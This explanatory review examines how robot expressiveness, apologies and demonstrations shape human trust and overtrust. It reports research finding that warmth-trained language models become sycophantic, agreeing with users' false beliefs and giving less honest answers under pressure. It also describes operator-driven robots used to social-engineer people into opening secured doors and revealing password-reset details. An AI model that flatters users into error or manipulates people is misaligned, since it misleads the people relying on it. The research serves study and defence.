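An expressive robot can lose more trust after a mistake than a plain one and still be trusted more. The silent BERT2 scored 2.57 when it dropped nothing (candidate A) and 2.00 when it dropped an egg (candidate B), a loss of 0.57 points. The talking BERT2 that dropped an egg scored 2.66. Suppose that the missing candidate, a talking BERT2 that dropped nothing, would have scored 3.50. The error would then have lowered the talking robot's score by 0.84 points, more than the silent robot lost, but the talking robot still scored 0.66 points higher than the silent one after the same mistake. Any score above 3.23 for the missing candidate would give this pattern.

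The errors also differed in kind. BERT2 dropped an egg and corrected the mistake within moments, whereas Pepper was rude and illogical for the rest of the session. An interruption may well be more annoying from a robot that has been nodding and making eye contact than from a motionless one, but nodding has no such connection with dropping an egg. The results with Pepper may therefore be of little use in predicting how people react when a pleasant, talkative humanoid makes a physical error.

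BERT2 also apologised, whereas Pepper did nothing to repair its errors. Ayaz and colleagues say they want to find out whether an apology would restore trust in Pepper. If so, BERT2's apology could explain most of the apparent disagreement.

Pepper may have lost influence, while the faulty home robot did not, because Pepper's errors were in the advice itself. A man who heard a bad argument for taking some item to a desert island had an immediate reason to reject it. The home robot's faults were very little help in judging whether to pour the orange juice.

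Expectations probably play a part as well. De Visser argues that expressiveness sets a standard that the robot then fails to meet. In Hamacher and colleagues' study, three people said before the cooking task that they thought BERT2 could juggle. Two of them later gave all three candidates very low satisfaction scores and the maximum scores for feeling insecure, stressed and annoyed. Two people are too few to prove the point, but their reaction resembles the disappointment of toy-robot users whose expectations Paepcke and Takayama had raised.

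### What an apology restores

Naderi and colleagues measured trust before and after an apology, using their four-legged robot with a face on a small screen. Thirty students worked with it on two tasks. In one, it fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building, and in the other, it counted the bricks left in a storage area. In each task the robot first succeeded and looked happy. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

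In the fetching task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success and 57.0 after the failure. The apology raised it to 65.6, a recovery of 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and then rose to 61.8, a recovery of 38 per cent of the loss.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the apology. The robot apologized after every failure, so we can't tell how far trust would have recovered if it had stayed silent. People might give a milder answer because a few minutes have passed or because they are answering the same question again. A comparison with a robot that failed and left its screen blank would show how much the apology added.

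The robot's apology did more to restore how pleasant it seemed than how capable it seemed. After the failed delivery, ratings of its warmth and communication fell to the mid-60s, and the apology raised them to the high 70s, higher than before people had met the robot. Ratings of its competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s, and the apology raised them only to the low 60s. Even this smaller rise is hard to justify, because the robot had done no work since it failed.

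The questionnaire mixes the two kinds of judgement. Five of its 14 items ask whether the robot is friendly, supportive or pleasant, and whether it communicates well or gives good feedback. If people raised their answers to those five by 14 points and did not change the rest, the overall average would rise by 5 points. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that trust had recovered, even though nobody had become more confident that the robot would bring the right brick.

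Naderi and colleagues looked separately at the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots and found that the apology after the first failure lowered their trust further. Several of the more negative participants said that on a noisy, busy building site they would rather the robot fixed the problem at once than expressed regret. These groups are too small to generalise from, but the complaint is reasonable.

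When the researchers asked whether the robot should have another chance at a similar task, 90 per cent of participants said yes after one failure and 63 per cent after two. At both points the robot had succeeded as often as it had failed, so by Laplace's rule its estimated success rate was one half each time. Some people who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks were too many, so they seem to have paid more attention to the failures than to the successes. Others said that the apology justified one more try, which carries little risk when the task involves foam bricks.

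### The timing of an apology

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, compared apologies with silence and recorded what people did. Their robot had no face and communicated through speech bubbles in an online simulation, so the experiment tested only words. It led each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a long detour. A fire alarm then sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out, either by following the robot to an unmarked exit or by following signs to a marked one about as far away.

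In the emergency, 71 per cent of people followed the robot if it had earlier led them efficiently to the meeting room, but only 24 per cent did if it had taken a detour. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if the robot gave it on arrival at the meeting room. If it gave the same kind of message during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed the efficient robot. An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect, so the messages didn't work just by drawing attention to the robot.

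The evidence for timing is stronger for promises than for apologies. In a direct comparison, the late promise clearly worked better than the early one. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the early and late apologies about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't remember the robot's message, which left only 25 to 41 people in each group that received one. These people had paid attention to the robot, and less attentive people might be harder to win back.

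Everyone in the analysis remembered the message they received, so forgetting can't explain why early messages failed. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to be a better guide "next time" is vague because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" applies to a decision the person already faces. A designer who wanted people to follow a robot would therefore save the promise for the moment of decision, when people have the least time to ask whether anything has changed.

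### When repair brings back overtrust

One of the messages in the simulated fire was "This exit is closer." It also persuaded people, although the exit was no closer than the marked one, and participants did not check. Nobody was harmed, because the robot did lead to an exit, but the same false message could presumably have led people to a locked door.

Trust repair restores overtrust when it persuades someone to rely on a robot whose actual reliability is still below the threshold. In the earlier example of good and poor robots, a person who trusted the robot because it smiled, then saw it fail once, would estimate its reliability at about 72 per cent. For an apology to raise that estimate to the 85 per cent threshold, good robots would have to apologise after failures five times as often as poor ones. If every robot apologises after every failure, the apology should not change the estimate.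 Four successful jobs in a row would also be enough to bring the estimate back to the threshold.

Forgiving every robot that apologises would do users more harm than good. Suppose that half of all robots are good and half are poor, and that every robot that fails at its first job apologises and wins its user back. If the poor robots fail eight times as often as the good ones, eight out of every nine robots that apologise are poor. If each further use gains the user an average of 2.0 with a good robot and loses 5.0 with a poor one, users lose an average of 4.2 per use across all nine.

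Of the nine robots, only the ninth justifies trust repair. Someone who gives up on it after one failure misses a gain of 2.0 each time they would have used it. An apology that brings this person back helps them even though the robot hasn't improved, because it was already good enough. But the apology sounds the same from all nine robots, so people can't tell from it whether a robot is good enough to use.

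Good work can restore trust in a robot without an apology, and it is better evidence of reliability than an apology. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss. The arm had no face and never apologised. Some people first saw it fail, but everyone then saw it succeed twice. After those successes, 95 per cent bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence.

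This was the right bet, because one failure and two successes give an estimated success rate of 3/5, which is above one half. That rate would be far too low for a job that needs 85 per cent. Yet people who had seen a failure ended up more confident in the robot than they had been before they saw it do anything. If the same two successes reassured a nurse about a robot that carries medicines, the nurse would be trusting it again too soon.

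A quick recovery also seems to count for less when people can compare robots, which someone with a single robot at home can't do. In the videos where the arm failed and then immediately succeeded, the failure did not detectably reduce people's confidence. The silent BERT2 that dropped an egg also succeeded on its next attempt, but participants had seen a version that dropped nothing, and none of them chose the one that had to try twice.

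### Errors that people don't notice

An apology and a loss of trust both depend on someone noticing the error, and some errors are easy to miss. Violette and colleagues showed different groups five kinds of failure. They scored each person's bet from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot) and measured how much the score changed after the failure.

| What the robot arm did | Average change in confidence |
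|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

Fumbling and freezing did the most damage, smoothly doing the wrong thing did less, and throwing away someone's thermos did none. Each group had about 30 people. After correction for multiple tests, differences this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the exact order may not hold up.

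The thermos result arose because 42 per cent of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded, although the water bottle was still on the table. Anyone who had bet on the robot then saw $2 deducted from their payment, which hinted that something had gone wrong. A household robot's owner gets no such hint and might not notice the mistake until they next want the thermos.

Unnoticed errors can mislead even someone who keeps an honest count. If the owner of the robot that succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time mistakes 42 per cent of its failures for successes, the robot will seem to succeed 87 per cent of the time, just above the 85 per cent threshold. The owner will go on using it and lose an average of 1.5 per job, even though no face or apology has swayed them.

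For errors like these, an apology would improve calibration because it would reveal a failure that the person had missed. But the robot has to detect the error first. In the experiments with BERT2 and the four-legged robot, the researchers knew when the failure would come and prepared the sad face in advance. A robot that mistakes a thermos for a water bottle and puts it in the bin doesn't detect an error, so it will look happy if its designers programmed it to do so after each completed job.

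Robot makers also have a commercial incentive to conceal failures. A robot that reported every hidden failure would seem to succeed 77.5 per cent of the time, while an identical robot that reported none would seem to succeed 87 per cent of the time. Buyers comparing the two would prefer the second. The mistakes that reduce trust the least may also be among the most dangerous, since a nurse will notice a tray of pills on the floor more easily than the wrong pills on the right tray.

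## Do the displays of today's humanoid robots say anything about their reliability?

The displays of today's humanoid robots mostly don't indicate how reliable the robots are, judging by the designs that robot makers and researchers have published. One program chooses the robot's words and gestures, and another moves its body. The most detailed descriptions include no way for an expected failure to change what the robot says. A home humanoid may therefore offer to fetch something in the same pleasant voice whether or not it is likely to succeed.

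### How a robot chooses its words and movements

A robot's gesture may depend on little more than a label chosen by a language model. *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) describes a small 3D-printed research humanoid that runs on a commercial language model. When someone speaks to it, the model returns a reply of about 30 words and one of five labels: greeting, happy, sad, serious or dance. A speech program reads out the reply while a controller runs the gesture for that label. The designers set the joint angles in advance and added some random variation to make the movements less stiff.

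The model picks the label from the conversation alone because the designers have not yet connected Botson's camera to it. None of the five labels represents doubt, so the robot has no gesture to signal that an answer is probably wrong.

Six people tried a crossword with help from Botson and from a voice-only chatbot that used the same model. They rated the chatbot as more helpful, by 4.33 to 2.83 out of 5, and on average had no preference when asked which they trusted more to be right. The sample is too small to draw firm conclusions, and Botson's mechanical voice counted against it, but its gestures gave it no obvious advantage.

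A robot that does housework also needs a policy, a model that turns camera images and a goal into movements. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes the one in NEO, the company's home humanoid. A language model outside the robot identifies the goal from its conversation with the owner. Another program turns that goal into a list of numbers for Redwood, the policy. Redwood runs on a chip inside the robot and combines the goal with camera images and joint sensor readings to update NEO's movements about five times a second.

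Information therefore passes from the conversation to the body, but 1X doesn't describe any passing back. When the language model accepts a request to fetch a cup, it thus has no evident way to estimate whether Redwood is likely to succeed.

Figure, another humanoid maker, connects language and movement more closely. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers. The slowest interprets scenes and language and puts actions in order, a faster one sets joint positions 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A slipping grip would presumably register in the fast layers first. A bystander would benefit only if that information reached the robot's voice or lights, which closer integration should make easier but doesn't guarantee.

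Sometimes a person controls the robot's body remotely instead. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that staff wearing virtual reality headsets control NEO during sessions the owner schedules. The robot's reliability then depends on the operator's skill and the connection as well as the hardware.

### Where a warning could come from

These systems produce information that could help predict failure. 1X trains Redwood on failed as well as successful attempts, and trains it to estimate the positions of NEO's hands and the relevant objects. If its estimate of a cup's position kept changing sharply, that might be a reason for NEO to hesitate before agreeing to fetch the cup.

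A newer controller offers a clearer signal of reliability. 1X (2026) describes a "world model" that generates a short video of NEO doing the requested job, and a second model that works out the movements needed to reproduce it. The video is sometimes visibly wrong. For example, when the task was to pull a tissue from a box, the video occasionally showed NEO picking up the box. When NEO acted on bad videos like this, it succeeded close to 0 per cent of the time.

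Suppose that NEO succeeds at a job 30 per cent of the time, and that half of its videos are visibly bad and always lead to failure. It then succeeds 60 per cent of the time after the other half. If its speech system could use this information, the robot could turn down the attempts that were bound to fail, but a 60 per cent success rate would still be too low for most jobs that matter.

The videos are a limited signal of reliability. 1X reports that they tend to be too optimistic, and that NEO may reach too far or not far enough even when the robot in the video succeeds. A person can pick out the bad videos, and 1X suggests that another AI model could too, but it left that for later work. 1X also uses a world model to predict how often different versions of a policy will succeed, which it describes as a way to choose between versions during development. An owner in the kitchen could use the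 same kind of estimate.

### What the robots display

NEO's appearance and manner are gentle. Its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a soft body in a knitted suit, neutral colours and quiet movements. NEO can talk with people, recognise when someone is speaking to it and remember earlier conversations. It can also look at the ingredients on a counter and suggest a dish, which may make it seem more skilled at kitchen work than its hands are.

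Pagliarani and colleagues argue that expressive faces, soft fabrics and carefully chosen videos lead people to trust many home robots before seeing them work. In their view, decades of fiction have taught people to see large eyes and soft features as kind, and an armoured humanoid figure as competent. If they are right, the armoured look is the more direct cause of overtrust, because it changes what people think the robot can do.

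The friendly part of a robot can even work without the rest of it. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head with no body that would sit on a mantelpiece and control the house. It could be as pleasant to talk to as the full robot, even though it couldn't carry anything.

The lights around NEO's ears change colour when a remote operator takes control, and the owner has to consent to each session. The lights show who is controlling the robot, but not how well the job is likely to go.

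### Demonstrations and measured rates

Makers publish many more videos than success rates. Figure's Helix 02 completed a four-minute task in a full-sized kitchen without human input, according to OODA Loop's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. This shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds, because viewers can't tell from a video how many attempts came before it. A robot that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a company could film an impressive success with an unreliable robot.

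NEO's measured success rates are much less impressive. 1X tested its world model on household tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Its chart appears to put pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face at zero, and the company says pouring and drawing remain difficult. In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from a box 30 per cent of the time when the model generated one video, and 45 per cent of the time when it generated eight and NEO used the best. If each figure comes from about 30 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in five.

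These rates come from a harsh test of NEO as a product, because about 98.5 per cent of the robot data used to train the model came from picking things up and putting them down, so most of the tasks were new to it. The rates also date from January 2026 and describe one controller, and NEO may do better at chores it has practised. But 1X ran the tests itself, on its own robot. It notes that it did not use blind evaluation when comparing versions of the model, so the people judging success could have known which version they were watching.

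The publicity for the same system gives a different impression. AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a company press release, quotes a 1X researcher saying that users can "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". A customer would probably take this to mean that the robot will succeed at the task, but the claim may be literally true even if the robot fails, since a failed attempt to pour cereal is also an autonomous action.

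There is still little experience with humanoid robots in workplaces. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. It also cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that at most a few thousand of them are doing work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

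With so few robots at work, a clean accident record would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose three robots each work eight hours a day for 100 days and injure nobody. That is 2,400 hours without an injury, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 800 hours. At that rate, a robot working 40 hours a week would injure someone more than twice a year on average.

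### Who is doing the work?

Remote operators make it harder to judge a robot's reliability by watching it. Jang and colleagues say that NEO can do basic tasks on arrival, such as fetching items, opening doors for guests and switching off lights, and that owners can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. Their announcement gives neither a success rate nor the share of chores that operators handle. A year later, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO as a robot that works under an operator wearing a headset.

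Suppose that a robot completes 60 per cent of its jobs alone and 95 per cent with an operator, who does four jobs in every five. Someone who can't tell the two apart sees a success rate of

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

That is above the 0.85 threshold used in earlier examples, so they would rely on the robot. When the company withdraws its operators to save money, the rate falls to 60 per cent, but the voice, the face and the knitted suit stay the same.

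NEO's owners should be able to avoid this mistake, because they schedule the sessions and can see the ear lights. People who know NEO only from videos have less information. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports WIRED's finding that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a demonstration of NEO's new hands.

Viewers of other companies' videos often have the same problem. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small website Token Runner, checked whether ten videos from robot makers, or the pages they appeared on, said that the robot was acting by itself. Three did, all from Figure. One was partly labelled, five did not say, and the site could not check the last one, from 1X. Viewers can't count an unlabelled video as evidence of what the robot does alone, though a missing label doesn't mean that someone was steering it.

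### Can a warm manner make a robot less accurate?

Research on language models suggests that a friendly manner could make some kinds of reliability worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had another model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models.

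The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users who were wrong. When a question included the user's mistaken belief, their error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

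Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, but that accounted for very little of the difference in errors. Almost all of them scored as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not just become less capable. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the additional errors.

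Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations without changing the tone, and these models often declined as much as the warm ones or more. Llama, for example, lost 14 points on a mathematics test and 16 on a test of honesty. They conclude that the main cause of the decline is a mismatch between chatty training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

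This is a better control than the cold models, because rewriting replies to be direct and concise might improve accuracy and hide damage caused by the training data. But the same study contains evidence against warmth. Shi and colleagues built a second set of training examples that matched the tests more closely, with one version in which every reply was warm and another in which the tone suited the subject. The table shows the models' scores on the honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A perfect score is 1.

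| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The always-warm version did worst in all three models. Because the test has only 125 questions, the gap between the last two columns could be due to chance for DeepSeek-R1, but it is too large for that in the other two models. On most of the other tests, warm training with well-matched examples did little harm. Warmth therefore seems to be a smaller problem for general accuracy than Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, and a more serious one for honesty under pressure.

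Warmth training may also make models easier to trick into producing harmful content, as Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in how often their warm models refused harmful requests, so the effect may depend on the training data or the kind of attack.

None of these experiments involved a robot, so they provide no direct evidence of how well one grips a cup. In a design like NEO's, a company could retrain the language model to sound warmer without changing Redwood, and the hands would work as before. A system that uses one model for both conversation and planning might be more affected by such retraining, but these studies did not test one.

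A warmer language model could still affect a physical job by misinterpreting the request. Suppose that NEO interprets its owner's requests correctly 95 per cent of the time and then carries them out correctly 90 per cent of the time, so that it succeeds at about 86 per cent of jobs (0.95 × 0.90). If warmth training lowered the first figure by 7 points, to 88 per cent, NEO would succeed at about 79 per cent and fall below the 0.85 threshold, even though its physical skill had not changed. The 7-point drop comes from quiz questions, so this example illustrates how the damage could happen but does not estimate its size.

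### A hot pan

If a home robot chats while its owner cooks and then offers to carry a pan of hot oil to the table, the conversation will probably make the owner think somewhat better of its ability to carry the pan. The experiment by Cha and colleagues applies fairly directly, because it also took place in a kitchen and found that a talking robot seemed more capable of household jobs than a silent one.

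Saying that they would hand over the pan is an extrapolation. Cha and colleagues' participants only rated videos. Hamacher and colleagues' participants took objects from a talking robot's hand, but the objects were polystyrene eggs, and people may be more careful with hot oil.

NEO's strength doesn't show how reliable it is either. Jang and colleagues say that it can carry 25 kilograms, far more than any pan weighs, but the owner can't work out from this how often it spills. If a burn is 199 times as bad as a safe delivery is good, the robot has to succeed more than 99.5 per cent of the time to be worth using. After thirty perfect deliveries, its true success rate could still be about 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot was good enough, someone would have to watch it carry 598 pans without a spill.

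Few owners will do that, and they may instead rely on its record at other jobs. Pagliarani and colleagues warn against this, giving the example of a user who assumes that a robot that grasps things reliably will also hand them over safely. A few trips with cold water would be better evidence than months of neatly folded laundry. They could quickly show that a robot is clumsy, though a robot that spilled nothing might still be unsafe.

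### A report that medicine was taken

Suppose a care robot asks an elderly man whether he has taken his pills and sends the answer to his daughter. The research on warm language models is most relevant here, because the danger is in what the robot reports rather than how it moves. If the man wrongly says he has taken them, a sycophantic model may accept his word even though the pills are still in the box. He may also be sad or lonely, and warmth training did the most harm when users were sad.

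The daughter might not notice the extra errors. Suppose her father skips 10 doses in 100 but claims to have taken them all, and the robot always reports correctly on the doses he does take. A plain robot that catches eight of the skipped doses will report 92 doses as taken, two of them falsely. If warmth makes the robot miss one more, in line with the 11-point rise in errors, it will report 93, three of them falsely. The number of false reports has risen by half, but the daughter sees a slight improvement in her father's record.

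The 11 points may not carry over to a robot. Ibrahim and colleagues tested text questions with no camera and no pillbox, and a robot that can see the pills may be harder to mislead. A robot that records the weight of the box and ignores the conversation would avoid this error, but it could not detect whether he had swallowed the pills or thrown them away.

The man also might not be honest with the robot. If Hamacher and colleagues are right that people may lie to a robot that seems easily hurt, a sad face could lead to more false answers, which a warm model was more likely to accept. None of these studies tested the two effects together.

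### An alarm

The strongest evidence about guide robots is on whether people follow them. Nearly everyone followed the robots in the Georgia Tech fire study and the later building evacuations, and none of those robots needed an expressive face. A person alone with a humanoid in a smoky corridor will therefore probably follow it, whatever its expression.

The claim that a humanlike face would lead more people the wrong way is an extrapolation. A face might matter more when a crowd is running in the other direction, but the crowd experiments did not vary the robot's expression. In Moshkina's study, a humanoid that displayed fear hurried people out of a mock disaster scene, but this does not show whether they would follow such a robot past a marked exit.

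The robots' measured success rates at pulling tissues and pouring cereal don't indicate how well they would find a safe route through smoke, because the tasks have almost nothing in common. A maker that wanted to sell a humanoid as a guide would have to test that ability separately.

A staged fire would also be a good way to test for a possible fault in NEO's design. 1X does not present NEO as an evacuation guide, but according to its description of Redwood, the movement model runs on the robot and the speech model runs outside it. If a fire cut the network connection, a robot built this way might still move but could no longer converse or take new spoken instructions. People following it could not easily tell whether it was leading them out or continuing its last task.

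### When expression makes a robot safer

Expression can also prevent accidents by showing people what a robot is about to do. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot is not trustworthy if people can't anticipate its actions, however safe and capable it is. They give the example of an assistive arm carrying a cup towards someone. If the person can't tell whether the arm will hand them the cup or set it down, they may reach for it too early or too late, even though the robot is doing its job correctly.

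They separate two qualities. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if it reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. They measure legibility by asking how likely an observer thinks the true goal is at each moment, and they give more weight to the early moments, when there is still time to react:

legibility = sum of (weight × probability given to the true goal) / sum of weights.

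Suppose the arm is going to hand over the cup, and the weights for the first three seconds are 3, 2 and 1. With an ordinary movement, the patient gives the handover a probability of 0.5 after one second, 0.5 after two and 1 after three. Legibility is then (1.5 + 1 + 1)/6, or 0.58. If the arm turns towards the patient at once, the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and legibility rises to 0.82. This gives the patient an extra second or two to get a hand ready.

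More expression is not always better, even by this measure. An exaggerated swing towards the patient reveals the goal early but may look strange, which makes the motion less predictable, and a fast approach at close range can startle people. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want movement to convey most of what the robot is about to do, with lights, sounds and gaze clarifying whatever remains ambiguous.

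None of this requires a friendly face. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid without requiring a realistic face and emphasizes readable posture, gaze and approach. It recommends a neck that can turn and tilt, so that the robot can glance at something without turning its whole body and people nearby can see what has its attention.

This is a good argument for expressive robots, but it concerns what the robot is about to do rather than how reliable it is. A robot's glance at the table shows where it will move the pan, but not whether it will get it there. A clear signal mostly reduces the harm from a failure by giving people time to step back, and has little effect on the chance of success. It can still make an unreliable robot worth using, as can keeping a hand near the stop button. A reassuring smile without readable movement doesn't have this benefit.

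The benefit also depends on the signal matching what the robot does. Pagliarani and colleagues mention a humanoid whose gaze points to one person while its arm reaches towards another. This could easily happen if the conversation software turns the head towards whoever is speaking while a separate policy moves the arm. Someone who had learned to trust the robot's gaze would then be looking the wrong way when the pan arrived.

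## Can someone exploit the trust people give an expressive robot?

Someone can exploit people's trust in a robot. People have held locked doors open for a robot that asked them to, and have told a friendly humanoid the kind of personal details that websites use to reset passwords. It is much less clear whether an expressive face or voice makes this easier, because most of the experiments did not vary the robot's manner.

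Trust in a robot becomes a security weakness when someone other than the person its user expects is controlling it. An owner gets used to the robot's voice, face and record of completed jobs, and the voice and face stay the same if a stranger takes control. Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for attacks that manipulate people instead of breaking into a system. *Robot Social Engineering* (Postnikoff and Goldberg, 2018) applies the idea to robots, which can persuade, command obedience and lie.

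A robot's good record gives its owner little protection against a takeover. With the payoffs used earlier, a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time gains its owner an average of 2.0 per use. If the owner would lose 1,000 in a takeover, a one-in-500 chance of one on each use cancels that gain. As with other rare failures, the owner would be unlikely to learn of the risk from experience, because there is an 82 per cent chance of getting through 100 uses without a takeover.

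### A robot at a locked door

For *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot with no face at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator drove it and chose what its synthetic voice said. As people approached, it said hello and asked them to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

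In some trials the robot posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. It carried a box of cookies in a case with the company's name on it and said it was making a delivery.

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
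| Delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise made a large difference to people who were alone. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, but nobody gave that reason when it was carrying cookies. The case, the cookies and the explanation were used together, so any of them could have caused the difference. None is an expressive cue, but they gave the robot a role, much as the label "Emergency Guide Robot" may have done at Georgia Tech. *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance*, which studied robots asking to photograph people's identity documents, also found that the context of the request helped people work out the robot's role and judge how sensitive the information was.

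People helped the robot in 13 of the 15 encounters in which someone mentioned that it might be carrying a bomb. This is less alarming than it sounds because some people mentioned a bomb only in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about their concerns, and may not have been thinking of one when they held the door.

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust. By the definition used here, whether an entry was overtrust depends on how likely such a robot is to be dangerous. Most strange robots on a university campus probably belong to researchers, as this one did, so a student who held the door may have judged the risk reasonably, but an attacker can count on people making that judgment.

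Robots may not be much better than people at getting into restricted areas. Booth and colleagues mention a US government test in which undercover agents followed airport staff into such areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The attraction of a robot is that the person responsible can be somewhere else. Aroyo points out in a doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, that the internet already gave con artists distance and anonymity, and a robot would also let them move around and record things.

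*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trick with Pepper, the humanoid from the brain-activity study. An operator drove it to a secured door in a Ghent office building, where staff had strict instructions to let nobody through. People let it in on 40 per cent of 20 encounters. When it came back at lunchtime with a pizza, they let it in on every one of about a dozen encounters.

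Without a disguise, the faceless robot at Harvard got in on 13 of 30 attempts (43 per cent), counting individuals and groups together. Pepper's large eyes and humanlike body therefore gave it no visible advantage, although the buildings and the people were different. As a courier, Pepper got in 100 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the Harvard robot, but that gap could be due to chance. The pizza also filled Pepper's hands, which gave people an obvious reason to open the door for it.

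### Personal questions and a bet

The best-known experiment on this subject used a much more expressive robot. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) followed a con artist's usual steps of gathering information, building trust and then exploiting that trust. Their robot, a child-sized humanoid called iCub, made eye contact, moved its lips as it spoke, showed emotions with lights behind its face, gestured, and shifted slightly as if breathing. On average, the 61 Italian participants guessed its age at just under 12.

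In one experiment, participants expected a treasure hunt but didn't know that the robot iCub would first chat with them for three to five minutes. An experimenter outside the room controlled the timing of its lines. Between jokes, iCub asked for their full name, date of birth, employer's name, siblings' names, pet's name and Facebook username. The researchers had based most of the questions on ones that websites use to reset passwords. Ninety-two per cent of participants answered all of them. They rated the questions as not very intrusive (2.4 out of 7) and said they had answered honestly.

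Five people said they felt more open with iCub because a machine can't judge them or have ulterior motives. This may be true of a machine, but a person was controlling the conversation and keeping the answers.

In the treasure hunt, participants had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50. iCub ran by itself in this part, and its clues were always correct. People looked where it pointed 93 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the egg. They also came to depend on it more. At first, many who couldn't find the egg where iCub had pointed searched elsewhere on their own, but by the fifth egg everyone in that position went back for another clue. Only 38 people reached the fifth egg, so part of this change may be because those who ignored the clues had run out of time.

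The 37 people who found all five eggs could then keep the €7.50, or look for a sixth egg and either double their money or lose it all. iCub told them they should give it a try. All 37 gambled, including people who had scored as very averse to risk, and 62 per cent said afterwards that the robot had influenced them.

Since the possible gain and loss were equal, the gamble was worth taking only if the chance of finding the egg was above one half. Sixteen of the 37 found it. If the stakes had been real, they would have averaged €6.49 each instead of €7.50, but the researchers paid everyone €15. The success rate was close enough to one half that the bet may have been fair, and people who had just found five eggs had some reason to expect to find another. Many were also enjoying the game. No group received the same offer without iCub's encouragement, so all 37 might have gambled anyway.

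The bet is therefore weak evidence of overtrust, but the hunt is a good model of how a con works. After the robot has given accurate clues for five eggs, Laplace's rule puts the chance that its next piece of advice is good at 6/7, or 0.86. The rule assumes that this advice comes from the same source, with the same aims, as the earlier clues. An attacker can give honest advice while it does them no harm and save the dishonest advice for when they stand to gain. Losing did not seem to put people off the robot, since the 21 who gambled and lost liked iCub more afterwards than before they met it.

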